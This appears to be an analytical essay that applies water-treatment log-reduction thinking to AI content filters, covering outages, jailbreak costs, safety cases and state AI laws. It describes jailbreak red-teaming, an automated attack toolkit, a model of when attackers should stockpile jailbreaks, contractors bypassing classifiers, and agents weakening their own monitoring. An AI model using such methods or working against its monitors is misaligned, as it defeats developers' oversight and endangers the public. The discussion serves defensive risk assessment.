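Some failures are obvious. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) reports a problem lasting about 36 hours in a service that other developers use to check text for harmful content. IsDown's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) reports that requests to the same service failed or timed out for 1.3 hours in April 2026, until OpenAI added capacity. In both cases, the effect on users depended on what each application did when it got an error instead of a verdict. An application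 that released its answers anyway did so without this barrier, even though the fault was visible.

Microsoft advises developers to check that its content filter's result contains no error object. This suggests that an application can receive an answer the filter never finished checking, so the application's own code has to catch the failure.

*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a longer failure at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifier for biological risks never ran on the system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people used the system and held 133 million conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the classifier's logs, so anyone looking at the logs would have seen no alarms.

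Under California's rule on missing data, this classifier would have lost its credit on the first day. Checking the flag rate would probably have revealed the failure. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

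In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any classifier blocking biological content. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, so containing the problem within the next 90 minutes was of limited value.

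Partial failures can also last for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes software faults that made some of its models' answers worse in August and September 2025. The first, a routing error, affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and 16% at its peak on 31 August. The first fixes came in September. These faults did not involve safety filters, but if a similar error had sent 0.8% of requests around a 3-log filter, the filter's average reduction would have fallen to about 2 logs. At 16%, it would have fallen to about 0.8 logs.

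Designing for extra logs cannot solve the problem of unnoticed failures. The allowance in water is only 4 logs for a 6-log process because monitoring is supposed to end a failure within 15 minutes. If a filter may be off for most of a year, the developer needs a complete replacement running all the time.

### Whether to stop answering

A developer that detects a failed filter can withhold answers until the filter works again (failing closed) or release them unchecked (failing open). In the running example of 100 million exchanges a day, with one in 10,000 harmful, failing closed for 15 minutes withholds about a million answers to stop about 100 harmful ones.

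Withholding all answers when a filter fails is reasonable if the filter guards against instructions that could help someone build a weapon. It probably isn't if the filter guards against mildly bad advice, and some of the people left without an answer may have needed it urgently. A utility can often switch to another source of water. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to send requests to a less capable model, or to withhold answers only on the subjects the failed filter covers, if something else can still recognise those subjects.

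California's two thresholds offer a better rule than always failing open or always failing closed. The service can continue during repairs if the remaining filters still provide the minimum reduction, but must stop if they don't. A developer that needs 4 logs and has three independent filters that each provide 2 logs could lose any one of them and keep running. With only two filters, it would have to shut down at every fault, and its staff would be under constant pressure to override the rule.

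### After the text has left

After a failure at a water plant, the affected water takes a little time to flow through the pipes to customers. A developer can create a similar delay by holding each answer until the last filter has finished. Many services instead display text as the model writes it, so if the filter fails halfway through an answer, the user has already seen the first half.

After contaminated water has reached homes, a city can still tell people to boil it, as Milwaukee did. A developer can also warn a user who received dangerous medical advice by accident. But a warning is useless if the user wanted the harmful text, because they can copy it and pass it on.

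If a developer has kept the conversations, it can run a repaired filter over everything that passed during the outage, whereas a utility cannot go back and test water that people have already drunk. Anthropic already looks for jailbreaks offline, using classifiers more powerful than its real-time ones.

After the contractor outage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff then read the 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk and that did not come from authorised red-teaming. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* reports that they found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. That is fairly reassuring, though it depends on the scan having picked out the right 62 from 133 million. The users were also contractors who were mostly doing their assigned work, and the same 11 months without a filter on a public service could have had a much worse outcome.

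## When the hazard is an attacker who adapts

When a membrane stops one virus, later viruses are no more likely to get through, but a person stopped by a filter can read the refusal, reword the request and try again. They can also publish any wording that works so that others can reuse it. A miss rate from a fixed test set measures the filter's performance on that set, but an attacker can send something else.

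### The case against counting failures

Risk analysts have debated this problem in terrorism. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to applying methods developed for engineered systems to people who research their options before deciding what to do. They warn that estimated attack probabilities may be "worse than useless when the attacker knows things our analysts do not".

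Suppose a filter catches everything on nine topics and nothing on a tenth, and the developer doesn't know which topic that is. If the test set covers all ten equally, the filter misses 10% and earns 1 log. But an attacker who has found the weak topic can get everything on that topic past the filter.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* draws the same lesson from computer security, where engineers have to "defend against intelligent adversaries who will seek out any flaw in our defense". A critic of Dung and Mai called their study of correlated failures irrelevant because an intelligent adversary can make safeguards that normally fail separately fail together. The critic thought AI safety should borrow only from fields that face such an adversary, which would exclude water treatment, but allowed that the analysis might help with current systems.

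Some experimental evidence supports this. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked the layers of a defence in turn and found the defence much weaker than standard tests had suggested.

The critic is right that a covariance measured on ordinary harmful outputs does not limit what an attacker can achieve. But shared weaknesses still matter, because a disguise that fools two similar filters is probably easier to find than one that fools two different filters. Using different filters makes the attacker's work harder, though not by the factor that adding their log reductions would suggest.

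An attacker can overcome a filter's credited protection just by trying many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures include 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Against a filter with 3 logs of credit, it would take about 700 attempts to reach the same odds, which is six hours' work at the pace of Anthropic's red-teamers. An attacker may need fewer attempts if they learn from each refusal, or more if they keep sending near copies.

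### Bans, repairs, silence and secrecy

One way developers can make the search harder is to ban people who keep trying. If a developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, those 700 attempts take about 70 accounts. How much this slows the attacker depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and developers may know very little about who their users are. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

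Bans also affect innocent people. In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, about five out of six blocked exchanges were harmless, so a strict rule would soon lock out biologists and security researchers. A ban also depends on the developer noticing an attack, so an attacker whose first attempts succeed may never trigger one. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Its staff can then look for attacks that the filters missed.

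Rapid repair has a better record, though the best-known example is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and the government issued its order on 12 June. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic disputes how much the bypass mattered, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. By 30 June it had trained the classifier described earlier, which also flagged more harmless coding requests. But only a small group could use the model for most of that time, so Anthropic did not have to outpace attackers while making the repair.

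Repair also depends on the developer agreeing that a report is serious. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies.

An agreed severity scale would help. Anthropic has drafted one that scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

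No developer can repair a weakness that an attacker is keeping secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of when an attacker should use one. A secret jailbreak has a half-life of h months, because the developer may close the gap by accident or somebody else may report it. Meanwhile, models become more useful to misuse. The essay assumes that a jailbreak gains one unit of value each time capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

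value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time, Δ = h/ln 2 − τ. The essay uses a current doubling time of 4.3 months. The attacker should then wait about 13 months if the half-life is a year, and use the jailbreak at once if the half-life is under three months.

The growth in value is a guess, and not every attacker plans ahead. But the model gives a reason to distrust a record of few serious attacks, since the developer may be seeing only the ones that attackers were willing to reveal. Fixing known jailbreaks faster does little about the hidden ones unless the fixes happen to block them too. Bounties may do more, because they pay other people to find and report what the attacker is hiding.

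Developers can also tell users less. A lock with two dials of 100 numbers has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks when the first dial is right, a thief needs at most 200 tries. A service can avoid giving a similar clue by sending the same reply whichever filter blocked a request. This takes the developer little effort, but the attacker can still see whether an answer was useful. Identical replies also annoy honest users, who can't tell whether to rephrase a question or complain. Anthropic does tell Fable users when it has blocked a request, which seems reasonable for a filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work.

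Secrecy about the filters is the weakest of these defences. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's classifiers should block, partly so that researchers and governments can debate what should be blocked. It could still keep the thresholds and training examples private, which would slow an attacker down. But these details can leak without the developer finding out. An assessor should therefore give the testers at least as much information as an attacker might obtain, and give no credit for secrecy.

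### Putting a price on a jailbreak

All of these defences make an attack harder without making it impossible. Anthropic says it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very hard to produce, and it expects that somebody will eventually find a universal one. It therefore makes sense to measure how much effort an attack takes.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures in dollars how hard it is to develop a jailbreak. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry. Developing an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak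 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

These July 2026 figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some of the models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but a developer can't judge from them alone whether $14,000 is enough, because that depends on how many people would pay it and what they could do afterwards.

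### The safety case of Clymer and colleagues

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to answer this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as spending more than two weeks on the project.

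The developer first measures the effort needed to evade the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to the harm. The people who build the safeguards don't see it.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give.
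3. The developer plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests that person had fulfilled after a given time.
4. Red-teamers don't lose their accounts, since that would waste their time. The developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

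The second part, the "uplift model", converts this effort into risk:

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded version. The curve for the guarded version comes from the second of these:

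p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice makes Q requests per week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. With safeguards, a novice who completes all r requests has the same chance of success but takes longer, and some novices give up first. The uplift is the annual risk with the guarded assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant.

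Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and each sends 20 requests in a 40-hour week, or one for every two hours of work. The red team needs four more hours per request to evade the safeguards. At that rate, the work takes three times as long, so a novice needs 12 weeks with the guarded assistant to do what would take four weeks with the unguarded one.

| Time the novice will spend | Novices per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
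| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 36 weeks | 10 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.74 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.08, or one every 12 or 13 years. The safeguards cut the added risk by about 90%, or 1 log, even though the red team got past them every time. A challenge test that recorded only whether each request eventually got through would have earned them no credit.

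Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on how much damage an attack would do. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a comparable model. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase equals 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If safeguards cut the added risk by the same nine-tenths, about 1,300 expected deaths a year would remain.

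### Keeping the estimate up to date

A membrane can go for years without a new challenge test if it keeps passing its daily pressure tests. Clymer and colleagues, however, expect safeguards to weaken as more people attack them. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, and its members can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice might. The developer retrains the assistant and the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

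To check whether a month is short enough, the group simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. The risk rose gradually because novices still needed weeks or months to finish their attempts. With the group's example settings, it took three months to pass the threshold. California's 15-minute limit on an ultraviolet failure doesn't have a similar delay behind it, since people drink the water the same day.

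### Where the argument is weakest

The group calls the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and most of those parameters come from expert judgement. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, another paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had to rely partly on a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. A wrong assumption about how attackers behave is harder to allow for than uncertain numbers, which a developer can handle by choosing pessimistic values.

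The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent and fixed in number. In the simulation, a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start, but news of a working method would probably attract more people. In the worked example, a public jailbreak that removed all the evasion time would raise the uplift from 0.08 to 0.74 successes a year. If it also doubled the number of novices, the uplift would be 1.56.

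The month for repairs also starts only when the developer notices the problem, and this is where stockpiled jailbreaks weaken the argument most. If the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, a jailbreak kept private for more than two of those months would leave too little time for repairs.

An average evasion time can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the safeguards require eight weeks of searching for one universal jailbreak, instead of four hours for every request. A novice with 12 weeks would have only four left for the project, so the outcome for that person would be the same as with the four-hour delays. But a novice with 36 weeks would have 28 left and would do almost as well as with no safeguards. The developer therefore has to use the shape of the red team's curves, including those of its best members.

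The argument covers only novices, so the developer needs other evidence that the assistant doesn't add much to what skilled and well-funded groups can do. It also assumes the harm takes at least two weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open question, and a cyberattack that needs only a few answers from the assistant could be over before the first repair.

The baseline causes a different problem. Uplift is measured against a world without this particular assistant, but that world still contains other companies' models. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others, and Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June partly by pointing out that other models could do the same things. That is a fair point about what one release adds, but if every developer counts its competitors' models in the baseline, each can report a small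 uplift while the total risk stays high.

Even so, an uncertain estimate of effort is more useful against attackers than a precise miss rate on old attacks, because the estimate accounts for persistence, bans and repairs, which the miss rate leaves out.

### Where a miss rate still works

A rate-based credit stays valid for chance failures with ordinary users until the model or the traffic changes. These users aren't searching for gaps, so Brown and Cox's objection doesn't apply to them.

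For deliberate misuse, the credit describes how well the filter stops the methods people are using now, and it lapses when somebody finds and shares a better one. Suppose that twice a year, a universal jailbreak circulates for two weeks before the developer repairs the filter. Against people who use it, a 3-log filter averages only about 1.1 logs over the year, the same as if it had been switched off for those four weeks. A determined attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it private can reduce the credit to zero without anyone else noticing.

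The credit doesn't hold for a model that works against its own filters, even if effort is measured in human hours, because such a model has no account to lose and needn't give up after 36 weeks. Clymer and colleagues set this possibility aside because they thought a misaligned model was unlikely to have goals that involved helping novices cause mass harm, and that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason doesn't apply to a model that produces harmful output for its own purposes. The second was a judgement about the models of early 2025, made well before OpenAI reported agents weakening their own monitoring. A developer can instruct a model to get harmless marked text past the filters and count how often it succeeds, but a low count is reassuring only if the model was really trying.

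## Making the release decision: a worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that will give 1 billion answers a day. Without filters, one answer in a million would be seriously harmful, and the target is at most one such answer reaching a user each year. These figures are invented. The example covers only chance failures with ordinary users, for which a miss rate is still a sound measure. For deliberate misuse, the developer would also need to estimate how much effort an attack takes.

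### The ledger

| Entry | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Answers a year | 365 billion |
| Raw rate | 1 in 1 million |
| Harmful answers a year before filtering | 365,000 (1,000 a day) |
| Tolerated harmful releases | 1 a year |
| Required reduction, log₁₀(365,000) | 5.56 logs |
| Credit needed from each of two independent filters | 2.78 logs |
| Miss rate at that credit | 1 in 604 |
| Harmful test outputs per filter, with no misses | about 1,800 |

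Testing the filters separately takes about 3,600 harmful outputs in total. To demonstrate 5.56 logs directly, the developer would have to send about 1.1 million harmful outputs through the two filters and see none get past both. Sampling finished answers would take 1.1 trillion answers, or three years of the model's traffic.

The developer needs separate evidence for the raw rate. Showing by sampling that it is no higher than one in a million requires grading 3 million unfiltered answers and finding none harmful, which is far more work than both filter tests together.

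A filter has to be much better than its credit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses one output in 604 has only a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 1,800 trials without a miss, while one that misses one in 6,000 has about a 3 in 4 chance. A single miss lowers the credit to about 2.6 logs, and the developer would need about 2,900 outputs in total, with no further misses, to support 2.78. The protocol should specify in advance whether the developer may extend the test, because stopping as soon as the results are good enough overstates the credit.

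Each clean test supports its limit with 95% confidence, so we can be only about 90% confident that both limits hold (0.95 × 0.95). Including the limit on the raw rate lowers this to about 86%. Testing each filter on about 2,200 outputs instead of 1,800 would raise the joint confidence for the two filters back to 95%.

This correction matters less than it seems to, because the release decision depends on the product of the two miss rates. If the filters were independent and the pair missed more than one output in 365,000, the 3,600 trials would produce at least six misses on average, and the chance of seeing none would be at most one in 400. Sampling error in the filter tests is therefore a small worry, provided that the filters are independent.

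### If the misses overlap

The two clean tests provide almost no evidence of independence. They contain no misses, so nobody can check whether the filters miss the same outputs. The number of harmful releases depends heavily on the answer:

| Share of each filter's misses that the other also misses | Harmful releases a year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.17% (independent) | 1 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 50% | about 300 |
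| 100% | about 600 |

An overlap of 1% would be hard to notice, and it already produces six times the tolerated number.

Suppose the assessor adds credits only up to the total that a joint test supports, as suggested earlier. If the developer tested both filters on the same 1,800 outputs, that joint test supports 2.78 logs for the pair, so the release fails. It would still fail after a joint test on 30,000 outputs in which no harmful output passed both filters. That result would support 4 logs and leave an upper limit of about 37 harmful releases a year.

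The developer could still release the model to fewer people. With 4 logs for the pair, it would meet the target at about 27 million answers a day, and with 2.78 logs, at about 1.7 million. It could raise the limit as results from larger joint tests came in. A staged release would also let the developer check the raw rate on real traffic, though a small group of early users may not behave like the public.

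### Which input matters most

The table gives the required reduction, in logs, for other raw rates and tolerated numbers at the same traffic.

| Raw rate | 100 releases a year tolerated | 1 a year | 1 a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.56 | 7.56 | 9.56 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.56 | 5.56 | 7.56 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.56 | 3.56 | 5.56 |

A hundredfold change in either the raw rate or the tolerated number moves the requirement by 2 logs. For a requirement of 7.56 logs, the developer needs about 18,000 clean trials of each filter if it tests them separately, or about 110 million if it tests them together.

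The raw rate is poorly measured. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by 1.3 logs on average, and an error of that size in the unsafe direction would mean 20 harmful releases a year instead of one. Traffic is easy to count. The tolerated number has no measurement error, and the main risk is that somebody relaxes it to suit the test results.

In this case the overlap between the filters matters most, because it can add as much as 2.78 logs of error and the cheap tests don't detect it. Money for further testing should go first to the joint test, then to measuring the raw rate. More separate trials of each filter would add little.

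### What the file should contain

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to explain why the evidence should change their minds. Test results alone don't provide that explanation, and neither does a list of good practices the developer followed.

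For the invented model, the file would need at least these entries:

1. The target, with the figures behind it, the class of harm it covers, who chose the tolerated number and when.
2. The credit for each filter, with the challenge set, the number of misses, the operating envelope and the share of harmless answers blocked (at Anthropic's 0.05%, one filter would block 500,000 a day).
3. The evidence of independence. This means the joint test, plus a list of everything the filters share, such as servers, training data and written rules.
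4. The critical limits. Checking 2.78 logs takes about 1,800 test prompts, and a run every 15 minutes would add less than 0.02% to the traffic. A filter that really misses one in 6,000 would show a miss in about a quarter of these runs, so one miss should only trigger a larger test.
5. The shut-off rule. With one filter down, about 1.7 harmful answers get out per day. With both down, one gets out every 86 seconds, or ten in 15 minutes. The design has no spare logs, so the service must stop whenever either filter fails.
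6. The revalidation triggers. The developer should add growth to those described earlier, since doubling the traffic raises the requirement to 5.86 logs.

The file should also explain how the developer would notice a rise in the raw rate. California makes water utilities track county disease surveillance and sewage monitoring for signs of an outbreak. A developer could similarly watch the forums where people share jailbreaks.

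The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an illustrative objective that the system have less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If the invented model releases one harmful answer a year, it meets this objective only if that answer has less than a one in 10 million chance of leading to such an event. That might be true of bad medical advice, but it would be very hard to defend for working instructions for a biological weapon, so the tolerated number for that class would have to be far below one a year.

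Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. A ledger like this one can also give false assurance, since a reader may mistake 5.56 logs for a measurement when half of it rests on an assumption.

### Findings that should block release

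Some findings should stop the release even if the credits add up to the target:

- The joint test, at the planned traffic, allows more harmful releases than the target does.
- The filters fall short of the requirement in one language, format or interface that the service will offer.
- The developer deliberately breaks a filter and the monitoring raises no alarm.
- A route to the model goes around a filter. California forbids utilities to build a bypass around required treatment. Anthropic's contractor platform ran for 11 months with the equivalent of one.
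- Red-teamers hold a universal jailbreak that still works, or the developer has no estimate of the effort that misuse would take.
- The model behaves differently when it detects a test, or has acted against its own monitoring. The miss rates then describe only its behaviour under test.
- Somebody raised the tolerated number after seeing the results.

A miss in a challenge test doesn't belong on the list. It lowers the credit, and the lower figure goes into the ledger.

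### Who approves a water project

In California, one public water system takes responsibility for each direct reuse project and applies to the state for a permit. According to EPA, the application includes an engineering report, a joint plan with the partner agencies, an operations plan, a monitoring plan, and a demonstration that the utility has the skills, management and money to run the plant.

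The California Code of Regulations' *Engineering Report* section requires an engineer to take professional responsibility for the technical case. The engineer must be licensed in the state and have at least five years' experience since licensing in evaluating this kind of treatment. The report must explain how the project will comply with every requirement in the rules and include chemical analyses of the wastewater from 24 consecutive months. The utility updates the report every five years.

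An independent advisory panel, separate from the expert panel that reviewed the draft rules, reviews specific parts of the project. The California Code of Regulations' *Independent Advisory Panel* section lists seven tasks, including reviews of proposed alternative treatments, updated water safety plans and models of how water mixes in a reservoir. The required members vary with the task. Reviewing an alternative treatment requires a toxicologist, an engineer, a microbiologist and a chemist, while reviewing a reservoir model requires specialists in lakes and water flow. The State Water Board approves the panel, may watch its meetings and receives its results, but the panel doesn't approve the project as a whole.

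The board makes that decision. According to the State Water Board's *Notice of Public Availability of Changes to Proposed Direct Potable Reuse Regulations* (2023), it must first hold at least one public meeting. The utility must publish the plans 30 days ahead and notify every customer who receives a bill. The utility can't operate the project without the permit, and the board may inspect the plant and its records at any time afterwards.

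Twelve commenters on the draft rules asked for a "broad alternatives clause" to accommodate new technology, but the State Water Resources Control Board refused. A utility can propose an alternative to a particular requirement, but it has to show that the alternative protects people at least as well.

### What three state laws require

No law in California, New York or Illinois requires anyone outside the company to approve an AI model before release. The three states' laws on "frontier" models cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

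| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
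| Outside approval before release | No | No | No |
| Maximum rate of harmful outputs | None | None | None |

The central duty under SB 53 is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" as part of the decision to deploy a model. The law doesn't define adequacy. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and said it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Before or at release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

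New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten subjects and requires a description "in detail". The act also creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office might set technical standards, but the bill doesn't set a release rate.

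Illinois comes closest to requiring someone to sign. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed into law in July 2026, as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the lead auditor signs the report.

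That signature covers much less than a water permit does. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following that framework. The audit is also annual, so a developer could release and retire several new models between two reports.

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They exclude information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. Many of the harmful answers in the invented case would fall outside this definition, so the developer would have no duty under these laws to count them.

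### When developers call their safeguards sufficient

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes the frameworks' aim as keeping risks at an acceptable level. According to Buhl and colleagues (2024), the early frameworks set capability thresholds above which a model needs more safeguards. These thresholds determine when a developer must add filters, but the developer needs a second test to decide when the filters are good enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a safety case for this because it is hard to write fixed commitments for methods that change so quickly.

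Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is similarly flexible. It outlines processes that can incorporate better evaluations as they mature, and Microsoft expects to revise it significantly. This is sensible while the science is young, but it gives outsiders little to check a particular release against.

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published a framework with quantitative thresholds in August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its criterion for misuse, an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". That is a 1.3-log reduction, and a test of about 60 restricted queries would be enough to demonstrate it if none were answered. The essay points out that xAI didn't specify whether the test includes jailbreaks.

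This criterion doesn't depend on how many restricted queries the model receives, so it isn't a release rate in the ledger's sense. If 365,000 arrived in a year, a model that just met the criterion would answer about 18,000 of them. The same essay calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless". That is a fair judgement of how much safety they provide, although a published number at least lets outsiders calculate how weak it is. xAI (2026) released a new framework in June, so the threshold may no longer apply.

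A developer could put the whole ledger into its framework. The three state laws require large developers to follow what they publish, so the target would become enforceable. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The developer could still relax the target by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer can't be fined for missing a target it never published, the laws also give it a reason to leave the target out.
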